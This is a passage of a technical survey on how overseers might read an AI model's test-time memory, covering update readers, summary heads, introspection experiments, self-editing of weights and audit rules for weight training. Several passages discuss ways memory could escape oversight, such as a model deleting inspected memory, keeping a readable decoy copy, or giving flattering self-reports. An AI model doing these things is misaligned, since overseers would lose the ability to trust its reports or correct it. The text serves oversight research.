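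The reader was trained on 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours, using Qwen3-14B. A fact was kept only if the model could not answer a question about it before finetuning and could afterwards. If the reader misses a fact, then, it can't be because the model failed to learn it.

For each of 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours, the reader generated 100 descriptions. At least one was correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. The judge strictly required the complete statement, including the subject, relation, value and any necessary qualification. But allowing 100 attempts is generous, because an overseer would not know which description to believe.

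These figures understate how much information the reader gets from an update. Chen and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to the correct description with the matching update attached, and then with an update for a different item of the same type. The matching update lowered the loss by an average of 0.1255 per token. Over a 20-token description, that difference makes the correct text about 12 times as probable.

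Such a reader may therefore be better at checking a suspicion than at answering an open question. An overseer could write down a suspected instruction and test whether it is more probable with the suspect memory attached than with several unrelated ones. This works only for content that somebody already suspects, and an average advantage doesn't guarantee a clear result in any one case.

There is also some evidence that the reader links words to weights that affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues took the reader's gradients for a longer version of the description "refuse unsafe requests", used them to select 0.5% of the rows in the original model's weight matrices, and set those rows to zero. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. When they used a description of relaxed refusals instead, refusals fell from 57.9% to 55.4%. Gradients from the original model did not distinguish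 between strengthening and relaxing refusals.

### Why the scores differ so much

The three systems were answering different questions under different marking schemes.

| | Diff Interpretation Tuning | Introspection Adapters | Imprint Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content to report | A topic or headline | A behaviour | A fact or behaviour |
| Question | The same for every update in a task | Varies, sometimes with the type of behaviour | Chosen independently of the content |
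| What counts | Similarity from 1 to 5 | Any of an agent's ten guesses is right | Any of 100 descriptions is complete |
| Main result | 4.1 to 4.8 for topics, across five models | 59% on AuditBench | 2% of facts, 16% of behaviours |

The most important difference seems to be how exact the answer must be. In Goel and colleagues' topic test, "Artistic Expression" scored 4 out of 5 when the true topic was "Art Exhibitions". In their headline test, a summary scored 5 although it added a crowd of "over 10,000" that wasn't in the headline. Another summary got the subject right but reversed what happened, and scored 3. It described officials delaying road repairs, but in the headline they had moved library money to road repairs. Shenoy and colleagues' marking instructions accept "I have issues with response length" as a match for a model that gives very long answers. Chen and colleagues would reject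 all of these answers.

Goel and colleagues' work includes a more controlled comparison. They trained readers on the same set of updates to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic. These readers got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. This may be partly because a trigger is harder to recover than other exact content. A model only needs to recognise the trigger when it appears, and Goel and colleagues compare working backwards from that to reversing a one-way function.

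That explanation doesn't account for the facts in the Imprint Reader, because the finetuned model could state them when asked directly. The model seems to have difficulty finding a fact without a cue. A question about a river leads it to what it learned about that river, whereas a request to summarise what changed gives it nothing to look up. Test-time memory has a similar limitation, because every read needs a query.

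The role of hints is less clear than the table might suggest. Goel and colleagues asked the same question about every update in a task, so the question revealed that the answer was a topic but not which one. Shenoy and colleagues sometimes revealed more. For models that follow a crude rule, one of their questions describes the task to which the rule applies. The breadth of the training set probably matters more than hints, since each system did best on content like its training examples. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

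### Training the memory to be decodable

All these readers describe the weight update without changing how it is produced. The alternative is to train the memory itself so that a decoder can recover the text from it.

An early example is the In-context Autoencoder (2023), which compresses a passage into a short series of vectors. It is trained partly to reconstruct the passage from those vectors alone, so they have to remain decodable. The Mamba autoencoder in the previous section instead trained a decoder for a model that was already fixed.

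The same idea could work for fast weights by adding a term to the loss of the outer loop:

`L = (error in predicting text) + c × (error in reconstructing earlier text from S)`

Here S is the memory state and c sets how much weight readability gets. This works only if the reconstruction error can change how the slow weights write to memory. Zhou and colleagues show that this is technically possible in their robot models, where the task loss passes back through each fast-weight update during outer training, but they used it to improve the robot's actions, not to make the memory readable. Zhao and Jones train their slots by reconstruction, but the target is a value vector, so a low error doesn't mean that anyone can read the slots as text.

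Interference between writes is the obstacle to reconstructing every word of a text from the model's memory. Raw size isn't the problem, because the state of Qwen3.5-27B takes up about 75 times as much space as the token identifiers of a 262,144-token text. Storing enough to reconstruct every word would also compete with the model's other uses of its memory.

A successful reconstruction would mainly be useful for showing which parts of the text the memory still holds, because the overseer can already get the text itself from a token log. It would not show which parts influence the model or rule out that the memory holds anything else. A model could keep a readable copy of the text in some heads and use others for its decisions.

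### From finetuned updates to memory states

No one seems to have published a reader trained to describe the contents of fast weights in sentences. The Mamba autoencoder is trained only to reproduce the input.

In the closest recent work, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) translate Mamba memory states into ranked lists of words. For each layer, they compute a matrix J that describes how a small change to each number in the state would affect the model's final internal vector, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They then multiply J by the state and pass the result through the model's output weights to get a score for every word. This method is similar to the vocabulary projection in the previous section, but it also accounts for the average effect of later layers, so it can work on ordinary language models.

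Wang and Reid looked for ideas that a prompt requires but doesn't name, such as Seattle in a question about the state where the Space Needle stands. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the memory state revealed these ideas better than the vector that each layer passes to the next, on all six task types. For multi-step arithmetic, the state scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the vector scored 0.460. For poetry, the state scored only 0.101. The score is based on the word's best rank in the lists from 63 layers, so an overseer who doesn't know the answer would have to search all 63 lists.

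This is direct evidence that real memory states contain content that can be put into words. But a list of words doesn't show how they are related, so it can't distinguish "Alice owes Bob" from "Bob owes Alice". Wang and Reid also edited the states to replace one idea with another. On questions that needed a further step of reasoning, the model often output the new word itself instead of the answer that followed from it. So a word can be readable in the state, and even affect the output, without the model using it as a fact in its reasoning.

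Describing a test-time memory in sentences would be harder than describing a finetuned update, partly because the content is fainter. Goel and colleagues taught each topic with 270 examples, and Chen and colleagues trained on eight versions of each fact for 64 steps, whereas a test-time memory may process a sentence once and then start to fade it.

A memory state can also hold traces of thousands of tokens on many subjects, whereas most training updates in these experiments had one main topic, fact or behaviour. One reader found 16 of 52 habits, and *LoRAcles* tends to report only the most prominent changes, which suggests that a reader would easily miss a single unusual instruction.

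The strength of the content also varies with the gates and the length of the text. In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder ran into a version of this problem with adapters of rank 1 to 32. The reader worked only after rescaling made the size of each direction consistent across ranks. Rescaling a memory state is harder to justify, because an item's size partly determines how much it affects the model.

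Reading a memory state also changes it. A LoRA adapter stays fixed while the reader answers, but a gated-delta layer writes to memory with every token it processes. If the gate stays at 0.99, a question of 50 tokens leaves at most about 61% of the original content, and an answer of 200 tokens reduces that to about 8%. One solution is to freeze the inspected state, send new writes to a second matrix, and add the two results at every read. The reader would need training to use this setup.

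Supplying the state as input would avoid this problem, but a state is large. With one token per row, as in *Weight Oracles*, the 2,304 matrices in Qwen3.5-27B would take 294,912 tokens, more than the model accepts. Keeping only the few largest products of each matrix would make the input much shorter but could discard a small item that matters. The reader would also need every matrix in one standard form, a requirement that *W2T* (2026) describes for readers of LoRA adapters.

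### What a summary head would need

A summary head would be a trained reader that takes the current state of a test-time memory and produces a short description of it. Training it would require memory states paired with accurate descriptions. The states are easy to make because running the model over a text produces one without any finetuning, and a single long text can supply many states from different points.

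Accurate descriptions are harder to get. Another model could summarise the text, much as the *LoRAcles* dataset pairs each update with questions and written summaries of its 1 to 22 source documents, but such a summary may include details that the memory no longer holds. Training on those details would teach the summary head to guess. Its guesses would often be right on ordinary text, so the problem would be hard to notice.

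Chen and colleagues' method of selecting facts suggests a solution. The developer could remove the model's attention cache and ask about each detail twice, once with the memory state in place and once with an empty state. The description would include only details that the model could answer questions about with the memory but not without it. This would be imperfect, because a memory can influence behaviour without letting the model answer questions about it. In hybrid models, the test might also show that the state contains little by itself, as with Qwen3.5-9B, whose memory held a pointer to a fact stored in the attention cache.

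The training set would need examples that ordinary text rarely provides:

- facts that a later passage corrected, so that the summary head learns to report the current value
- rare instructions buried in long, unrelated text
- empty states, and states from similar texts that lack the detail in question, to discourage invention
- the same detail at different distances from the end, to teach it when a memory has become too faint to report

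Some training could work without written descriptions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained readers of activations partly by having them predict the tokens before or after the point where the activations were taken. A summary head could similarly be trained to predict earlier passages from the state, although this again rewards good guesses.

The computing cost looks manageable. For a summary head trained for Qwen3.5-27B on 100,000 texts of 4,000 tokens each, producing the states would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 15 hours on one H100 processor running at 400 trillion operations per second. Training on a question and answer totalling 250 tokens for each state would add only about three hours, because the states are frozen and training doesn't need to backpropagate through the texts. At the $2 an hour that Goel and colleagues assume, the total is less than $40. Failed runs, longer texts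 and imperfect use of the hardware could make the total many times higher, but it would still be small compared with the cost of training the model. Storing all the states would take 7.5 terabytes, so recomputing them would be simpler.

Writing and checking the descriptions would probably cost more than the computing. The developer would also have to repeat much of the work whenever the slow weights changed, because how the memory encodes its values could change too.

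The amount of computation a summary head needs depends on how often the overseer uses it. One question and answer of 250 tokens for every 8,192 tokens of conversation adds about 3% to the number of tokens processed. Asking after every 64 tokens would require nearly four times as many tokens as the conversation. Infrequent summaries can miss an item that enters the memory, affects an answer and fades before the next summary. An overseer could reduce this risk by running the summary head before consequential actions as well as at regular intervals. However often the head runs, a 200-token summary has to omit most of a large memory.

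## Giving the model access to its own memory

A model uses its test-time memory at every token, but the architecture has no operation that lists the memory's contents. To retrieve an item, the model needs an input that its slow weights turn into a query matching that item. If a user mentions Lisbon, the query may be close to something the model stored about Lisbon. The question "What have you stored?" also produces queries, but they match no item in particular. The model can sometimes retrieve several items in turn, when each answer leads to the next query, but it has no signal that it has found them all.

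The model also can't easily distinguish a stored item from a by-product of the arithmetic, because the matrix returns a vector for any query, and that vector doesn't show whether anything was ever written at that address. For example, after the two writes worked by hand earlier, a read with (0, 1), an address that no token wrote to, returns (−1.44, 3.52), a vector of length 3.8. A read with k1 = (1, 0), which the first token wrote to, returns a vector of length 4.1.

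A model finetuned in the ordinary way can also follow a rule that it fails to list when asked. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. On 100 new dishes, the share of its ingredient lists without any of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which usual ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five after training on example recipes and 0.07 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.48 before finetuning. It was better at predicting what it would use. Those predictions matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient.

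The training seems to have suppressed the words themselves, which may be a simpler explanation for part of this gap. Among answers describing what a professional chef would use, the share that included any of the five ingredients also fell, from 93% to 36% and 14%.

Three additions could help a model identify what is stored in its memory. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of them on fast weights, so the arguments for them are based mainly on how the memory works.

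### Feeding a readout back as text

The first design runs a reader, such as the summary head described earlier, and inserts its output into the model's context. It also needs a rule for when to run the reader and markers that separate the inserted text from what the user wrote. The model could then reason about its memory in words, notice that something is missing or out of date, and ask the user about it. An overseer would see the same inserted text.

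The summary's tokens would also enter the memory and weaken its record of the content they describe, as a trained reader's questions and answers do. The developer could prevent this by holding a at 1 and b at 0 for those tokens, so that the attention layers read the summary but the memory state doesn't change. The model would probably need training with this setup.

Without that protection, an error in the summary can become true because the model writes it to memory. For example, the reader might report an instruction that the user never gave. The model then stores the instruction in memory and may act on it. The next readout correctly reports that the memory contains the instruction, so comparing that readout with the state would reveal no mistake. Only a token log that labels inserted summaries would show where the instruction came from. Even with the protection, the model could still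 follow the false instruction while it remained in the context.

### Searching the log or the slots

The second design gives the model a tool for searching a write log or a slot table. The developer has to keep and index the log, and train the model to call the tool. The model could search the token log for words, or trace a current read to the writes that contributed most to it. With a slot table, the tool would get the passages from the source labels described earlier.

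The model would get the original wording, with its source and position, instead of a blended vector. It could also read the log from start to finish, which the memory doesn't allow. But the log lists what the model read, which may differ from what the memory still holds. If a user moved a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, the search might return only the message that said Tuesday. The model could then rely on that message even if its memory had the right day. As with any write log, a trace can also point to the wrong sentence.

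In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw records of their own behaviour in other conditions, their predictions correlated with what they did at 0.19 on average. A separate model's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. This evidence is indirect, because the records were of behaviour rather than memory, but it suggests that an overseer could get at least as much from a search tool as the model does.

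### A signal of how well a query fits

The third design gives the model a number with each read that shows how close the query is to keys it has written. The read itself doesn't contain this number, so the architecture must keep more information. One simple way would be a second matrix, C, that stores only keys:

`C_t = a_t C_(t-1) + b_t k_t k_t^T`

`match = q^T C_t q`

In the worked example, C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), which gives these scores:

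| Query | Read | Match |
|---|---|---|
| k1 = (1, 0), written first | (1.92, 3.64) | 1.36 |
| k2 = (0.6, 0.8), written second | (0, 5) | 1.36 |
| (0.8, −0.6), never written | (2.4, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| (0, 1), never written | (−1.44, 3.52) | 0.64 |

The signal distinguishes written addresses from unwritten ones. A model trained to use it could report that nothing is stored on a subject instead of treating whatever the matrix returns as a memory.

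But a good match doesn't show whether the stored value is intact. Both written keys score 1.36, although only k2 still returns what the model stored under it. k1 returns a blend, and the signal would make the model equally confident in both results. A poor match can also mislead, since the first value is still unmixed at the query (0.8, −0.6), which scores only 0.64.

The signal also weakens as the memory fills. With 128 key dimensions and 10,000 random keys that don't fade, the score for an unwritten query averages about 78 and typically varies by 1.1, while an exact match adds only 1. Fading reduces this background but also shrinks the contribution of older keys. The second matrix is as large as the state in these heads, so storing one for each head would roughly double the memory.

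In Zhao and Jones's slot memory, a starting point could be to give the model the distance between a query and the nearest half-keys. The softmax currently hides this distance, because the eight weights add up to one however poor the match. The model would also need a count of writes to each slot, since a nearby slot may be empty.

### What models report without special training

The adapters in the previous section were trained to elicit self-descriptions. Other experiments have tested what a model can report without such training, but none of them covered fast weights. Most concern finetuned behaviour or vectors inserted into activations, sometimes earlier in the conversation than the question about them.

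Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models finetuned to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that behaviour without being trained to. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with a rank-1 adapter in a single layer. A model trained to make risky choices described itself correctly in all its answers, and one trained to write insecure code described itself correctly in 85%. Models trained to manipulate a user into saying a secret word scored 66% for one word and 56% for another.

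Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of this by adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, so the model could describe itself this way without inspecting its weights. A vector that favours risk could make a model both choose the riskier lottery and answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. A fact stored under one key in a test-time memory has no such general effect, so these results are little evidence about whether a model could report it.

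*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models finetuned into harmful behaviour describe themselves as more harmful, and that their self-descriptions shift back after further training corrects the behaviour. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in those trained on code.

Self-reports are much less informative about behaviour that nobody deliberately trained in. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of only 0.04 when given just a description of the situation. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Larger models were not detectably better. The models' estimates for harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower when they were asked about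 themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. An overseer who asks a model whether its memory contains a harmful instruction might get a similarly generic and flattering answer.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Researchers who insert a concept into a model can check the model's report against what they inserted. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a vector representing the concept. Lindsey added this vector to the model's activations during a new conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

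Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an insertion, the production models never reported detecting one. A model can therefore sometimes detect a change in its internal state, but its failure to report one is weak evidence that nothing changed.

In another of these experiments, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey inserted the matching concept into the model's activations before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. A wrong entry in a memory readout might lead a model to explain and defend something that never happened.

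*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that noticing an insertion and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma3-27B. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn to use a match signal that carries no content. The model's failure to report insertions also seems to be partly learned, since removing the refusal-linked direction from its activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

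*Latent Introspection* reports the test closest to memory written during use. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it, so the only trace left was in the attention cache. With a plain question, the insertion raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a trace, the probability was 39.9% with an insertion and 0.8% without one.

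The model also often picked the concept from a list of nine, although it never identified cats or bread. But the prompt's effect was inconsistent, and the same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the insertion shifted answers to some confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. A version for fast weights would insert the concept into the memory state instead of the cache, but no one seems to have tried it.

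### A model that examines and edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* gives a model much more direct access. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 models of four sizes inspect and change their own slow weights. These models have gated-delta layers, but the tools gave no access to the memory state S. In each session, a model could:

- run Python code that read and replaced weight matrices, up to 200 times
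- run the weights up to 20 times, either to answer practice problems or to return the hidden states (each layer's internal vectors) for chosen texts
- compare the edited and unedited weights in a paired test

The tools block gradients and training. In the paired test, both versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The model then receives the average difference in accuracy, its standard error, and how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

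For the repair task, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model by replacing eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. An undamaged copy had to repair it and was told only that some values were corrupt.

The model first attributed the damage to the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in the output matrices of many layers. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model capped every weight above 15 times the median in the damaged matrix. It did the same in 19 others because it had misdiagnosed the damage as widespread.

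This raised accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%. The model had found the fault but hadn't worked out how far it extended. Its paired tests compared the whole edit with no edit, so they didn't show that the other 19 changes did harm.

The model also improved its undamaged weights. In each of eight sessions, any edit it had kept was tested on reserved problems. It withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8% by changing one setting in all 48 gated-delta layers, which according to the model makes them forget faster. This result is the most relevant to test-time memory, but the edit changed how long the memory lasts without showing what was in it.

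The smaller models failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits and at one point called itself "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion model first added random noise to its weights. After a test showed that this broke the model, it guessed at other changes, which also failed, then withdrew them all. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair results support this, but each model size had only one session. The self-improvement evidence is more mixed, because the largest model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token budget as the others. It succeeded only in later sessions with shorter, faster tests.

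Finding a stored fact would be harder than finding this damage, because an ordinary memory write would not stand out as much. The noise was 200 times the normal spread of the weights, and noise at 60 times the spread barely affected accuracy.

The paired test would transfer more easily. A developer could add functions that load a copy of S and save an edited version. The model could then erase a suspected item from the copy and answer the same questions with the original and edited states to test whether the item affects its behaviour. The model should edit only the copy, because if it could change its live memory, it could delete what an overseer is looking for.

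## Pairing weight memory with readable text

A developer can also leave the weight memory unreadable and give the model a readable memory alongside it. Many models already combine weight memory with attention over the text, so an overseer can read the tokens that attention uses but not what the weight memory has kept from the rest of the text. A system could instead store text first and train its weights on that text later. An overseer could then, in principle, trace everything the weights have learned back to the stored text.

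### Three ways to combine attention and memory

Titans comes in three versions that combine its deep memory with attention over recent tokens. Behrouz and colleagues call them memory as a context, memory as a gate and memory as a layer.

In the memory-as-a-context design, the model splits its input into segments. It uses each new segment's tokens to query the old memory and places the retrieved vectors in front of the segment as extra tokens. Attention runs over both, and its output then updates the memory. An overseer can measure how much each token attends to the inserted vectors, but this gives only a rough idea of when the model uses its memory, because the model reads the memory again after the update. Attention's output also contains some of the retrieved content, so the memory can store its own old contents a second time. In a write log, those contents would appear to come from the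 new segment.

In the memory-as-a-gate design, attention and memory process the same input in parallel. The memory receives the tokens directly, so its writes are easier to trace. But the model combines the two outputs through a nonlinear gate, so an overseer can't divide the result into shares from recent text and from memory.

When memory is used as a layer, the input passes through the memory first, and attention operates on the memory's output. Each entry in the attention cache still corresponds to a recent token, but it already contains information from the memory.

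| | Perplexity | Long-text reasoning | One retrieval test at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory without attention | 27.01 | 92.7% | 80.6% |
| Memory as a context | 26.67 | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Memory as a gate | 25.70 | 96.7% | 88.2% |
| Memory as a layer | 25.91 | 96.9% | 90.4% |

Attention improved every score, but the memory did well on long texts without it. An overseer who read only the recent tokens could therefore miss the source of many correct answers.

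We can sometimes tell that information came through the memory by how far back it appeared in the text. If every attention layer sees only the latest 1,000 tokens, 20 layers can still pass information across about 20,000 tokens, because each layer can carry it up to 1,000 tokens further. Anything older that affects the output must have come through the memory.

### Interleaved layers in current hybrids

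Stacking memory and attention layers was already the usual design when Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans, and Qwen3.5 uses it too. Qwen3.5's attention layers cover the whole context, so all of the text stays in the readable attention cache. But each token's cache entry also contains what the memory layers below returned at that position, so deleting the entry removes both the token and the retrieved material.

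An overseer could test whether a passage survives in the memory by deleting the passage's entries from all the attention layers and then asking the model about it. A correct answer would have to come from the memory state or from later tokens whose entries already contained the information.

Full attention also reduces the model's need to use its memory, as it did with the slot memories. The pointer in Qwen3.5-9B's memory is consistent with this, but that experiment used only short dictionaries, so other hybrids may behave differently.

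Some hybrids clear older tokens from the cache after compressing them into fast weights, so the model itself can no longer access the readable copy. Turing Post describes a design that makes extra passes over the recent context before clearing it, which helps most on tasks that need deeper reasoning. The extra passes help the model use the compressed memory but don't make that memory easier for a person to read.

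### Google's sleep framework

Google's sleep framework separates taking in information from storing it long term. Two of the Titans researchers presented it in October 2026 in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. A longer paper by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), *Language Models Need Sleep*, gives the details.

Attention holds the current text, and a chain of feed-forward blocks follows it. In most models these blocks never change after training, but in this design each block updates its weights at its own interval, for example every 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 tokens. Blocks that update more often hold newer material and lose it sooner.

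The model goes to sleep just before one of the faster blocks would overwrite what it holds:

1. It computes the block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small low-rank component, called an expert, to the next slower block.
3. It trains only this expert, until a student (the model with the new weights and the expert) behaves like the teacher (the model before the update).
4. It applies the new weights, and clears any experts that earlier sleeps added to the faster block.

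The model takes in little or no outside text during sleep. The teacher generates text, and the student learns from it by reducing

`L = (1 - λ) × D(on the teacher's text) + λ × D(on the student's text)`

where D measures how far the two models' next-token probabilities differ, and λ sets how much of the text the student writes itself. Behrouz and colleagues found that this gave the student the knowledge but not the habit of using it. They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the student continues passages that the teacher wrote. It earns a reward for matching the teacher's meaning and wording.

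A second phase, dreaming, generates training text about newly acquired material. The model writes several passages, called dreams, with the source in its context. At each layer with experts, the router also picks one expert at random, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the dreams with the highest gradient-based scores and a few random ones, then finetunes a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on the task, the model learns to write more dreams like the one used to train that copy.

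### How well it works

In the test closest to remembering a document, models answered questions about passages no longer in their context. The passages came from SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles. SEAL, in the table, is an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data.

| | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Finetuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
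| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep framework, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on generated text, which SEAL already did. The full framework added two to three points to SEAL's score.

Behrouz and colleagues also had models learn two unfamiliar languages one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of its gains, while one with three stages of consolidation translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. On mathematics, the framework raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2% on one competition, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on another. On abstract puzzles it solved 80%, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, but the test had only eight held-out tasks.

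These experiments change a model's weights after its original training, but they cover models of at most 8 billion parameters. They support the claim that consolidation helps a model keep what it learns, but they don't test whether an overseer can tell what it has kept.

### A rule for what may enter the weights

Storing text before training on it makes a simple audit rule possible: nothing enters the weights except from stored text. Let W_0 be the weights at release and T_n the stored text for the nth training session. If the system follows the rule, then

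`W_n = Train(W_(n-1), T_n, r_n)`

where r_n records the random choices made during training. Applying this repeatedly shows that the current weights depend only on W_0, the stored texts and those random choices. Whatever the model has learned since release must therefore have come from those texts, possibly in combination with what it already knew.

An overseer could search the text for planted instructions before a session begins. To find out what one document did, the overseer could leave it out, repeat the training and compare the two models. The overseer could also repeat a session unchanged to check that the stored text is the text the system used, as long as the training is deterministic.

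A token log provides a similar guarantee for ordinary fast weights. The main advantage of training in separate sessions is time for review. A system that trains overnight gives the overseer several hours to read the text and stop a session, whereas a gated-delta layer writes each token as it arrives.

The sleep framework would need changes to follow the rule. It would have to store the incoming text that its faster blocks learn from while the model is active, and everything the teacher and student generate during sleep. The text alone would be an incomplete record, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each position supplies 150,000 probabilities, but the text contains only one token. The log must therefore include either those probabilities or the teacher's weights and the exact text needed to recompute them.

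A stricter rule would allow training only on original documents. The SQuAD results suggest that this would lose most of the benefit, since finetuning on one passage without dreaming raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. A practical rule probably has to permit generated text and require the system to link each generated passage to its source.

Reviewers would then have to compare the two. The framework rewards a dream for improving a test score, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in the dream is true. The random experts also make unrelated material more likely. The model writes this text for its own training, and the wording could carry patterns that a human reader doesn't notice.

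### Known text, unexpected effects

The rule limits where new information can come from, but an overseer who has read all the text may still be unable to predict how training on it will change the model. Behrouz and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2026) on self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that has extra information. The trained models improved quickly on familiar mathematics but expressed less uncertainty while reasoning. Their performance on unfamiliar problems fell by up to 40%, which an auditor could not have predicted from reading correct worked solutions.

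A more worrying example is emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow material, such as insecure code, can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. An auditor could read every line of the code and not foresee this. Each session therefore needs a review of the text beforehand and tests of the model's behaviour afterwards.

The weights can also retain a fact after the text has been corrected. If a user moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday after the model has trained on a note about it, editing the note does not change the weights. The sleep framework may make this worse, because it freezes older parameters during consolidation to protect what they hold, which also preserves any outdated facts.

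If one of the separate experts holds what the model learned in a particular session, an overseer could switch that expert off as a possible remedy. But the model will have trained in later sessions with that expert in place, and a later sleep may already have passed the expert's contents on to a slower block.

The stored text must include every version that the model trained on, even those that users later corrected or deleted. This conflicts with a user's wish to have something erased. If the system deletes the text but keeps the weights, the information may remain in the weights, where nobody can read it, and the overseer loses the record of where it came from.

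### Notes as the readable partner

The text must be accurate to explain the weights. Most assistants with long-term memory currently use text alone. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a system in which Claude writes notes as it works, then later reviews them to reorganise them and correct mistakes. This review is also called dreaming, but it leaves the weights unchanged, whereas dreaming in Google's framework produces text for training weights.

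杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, describes an example from Claude playing a Pokémon game. Claude had recorded a building's position incorrectly and kept walking into the same trap because it trusted the note. During dreaming, it compared the note with the original session log, found the mistake and rewrote the note. It could do this because the system had kept the log, whereas a summary of the notes alone would have repeated the error.

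Organised notes can also help a model find information. A Korean-language summary of Anthropic's work, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that on 25 questions about company documents, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the marking criteria with search and a wiki built from the documents, and 53% with search alone. The wiki gave no clear advantage on a task where finding a single document was usually enough. In other tests, outdated notes and unchecked guesses made later work worse.

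Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, reports a similar problem from another study. After the facts changed, an agent that only ever added to its notes scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

### Maintained notes and re-reading compared

In *When Evidence Changes* (October 2026), Chu tested whether a model does better working from maintained notes or rereading the sources when the evidence changes. The experiment used public records from intensive care patients and two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The main task was to list a patient's medicines using only pharmacy documents.

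Some runs gave the model the current documents each time. The others gave it notes extracted from the documents, and kept them up to date in one of three ways:

- caching, which extracts facts again only from the changed document and has no summaries
- rebuilding, which produces all the notes and summaries again
- local repair, which redoes only the notes and summaries that depend on the changed document

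Every note was labeled with its source document. The models received all the notes at once, so search errors could not affect the results.

To count unsupported additions, Chu added a treatment record that mentioned another drug. The record was not a pharmacy document, so the drug should not have appeared in the list. The table shows how often it did for 20 patients whose records Chu had set aside for the final test.

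| | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the documents | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Notes, caching | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Notes, rebuilding | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Notes, local repair | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Chu predicted that models would make more of these errors with notes than when re-reading, but the final test did not support this. Earlier trials on eight patients had suggested it. Qwen2.5 made no such errors when re-reading but made them for two to four patients with notes. Mistral made them for five or six patients when it used rebuilt or repaired notes on longer records, and for one when re-reading. The final test used only short records, so it did not test whether notes do worse on long ones.

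The source labels did not prevent the errors. In ten of the earlier trials with short records, the model listed a drug even though its notes included a label showing that the drug came from a document it was not allowed to use. In another 38, the model had the same kind of note but left the drug out. Chu could use the label to trace how the drug reached the model, but not to determine why the model listed it.

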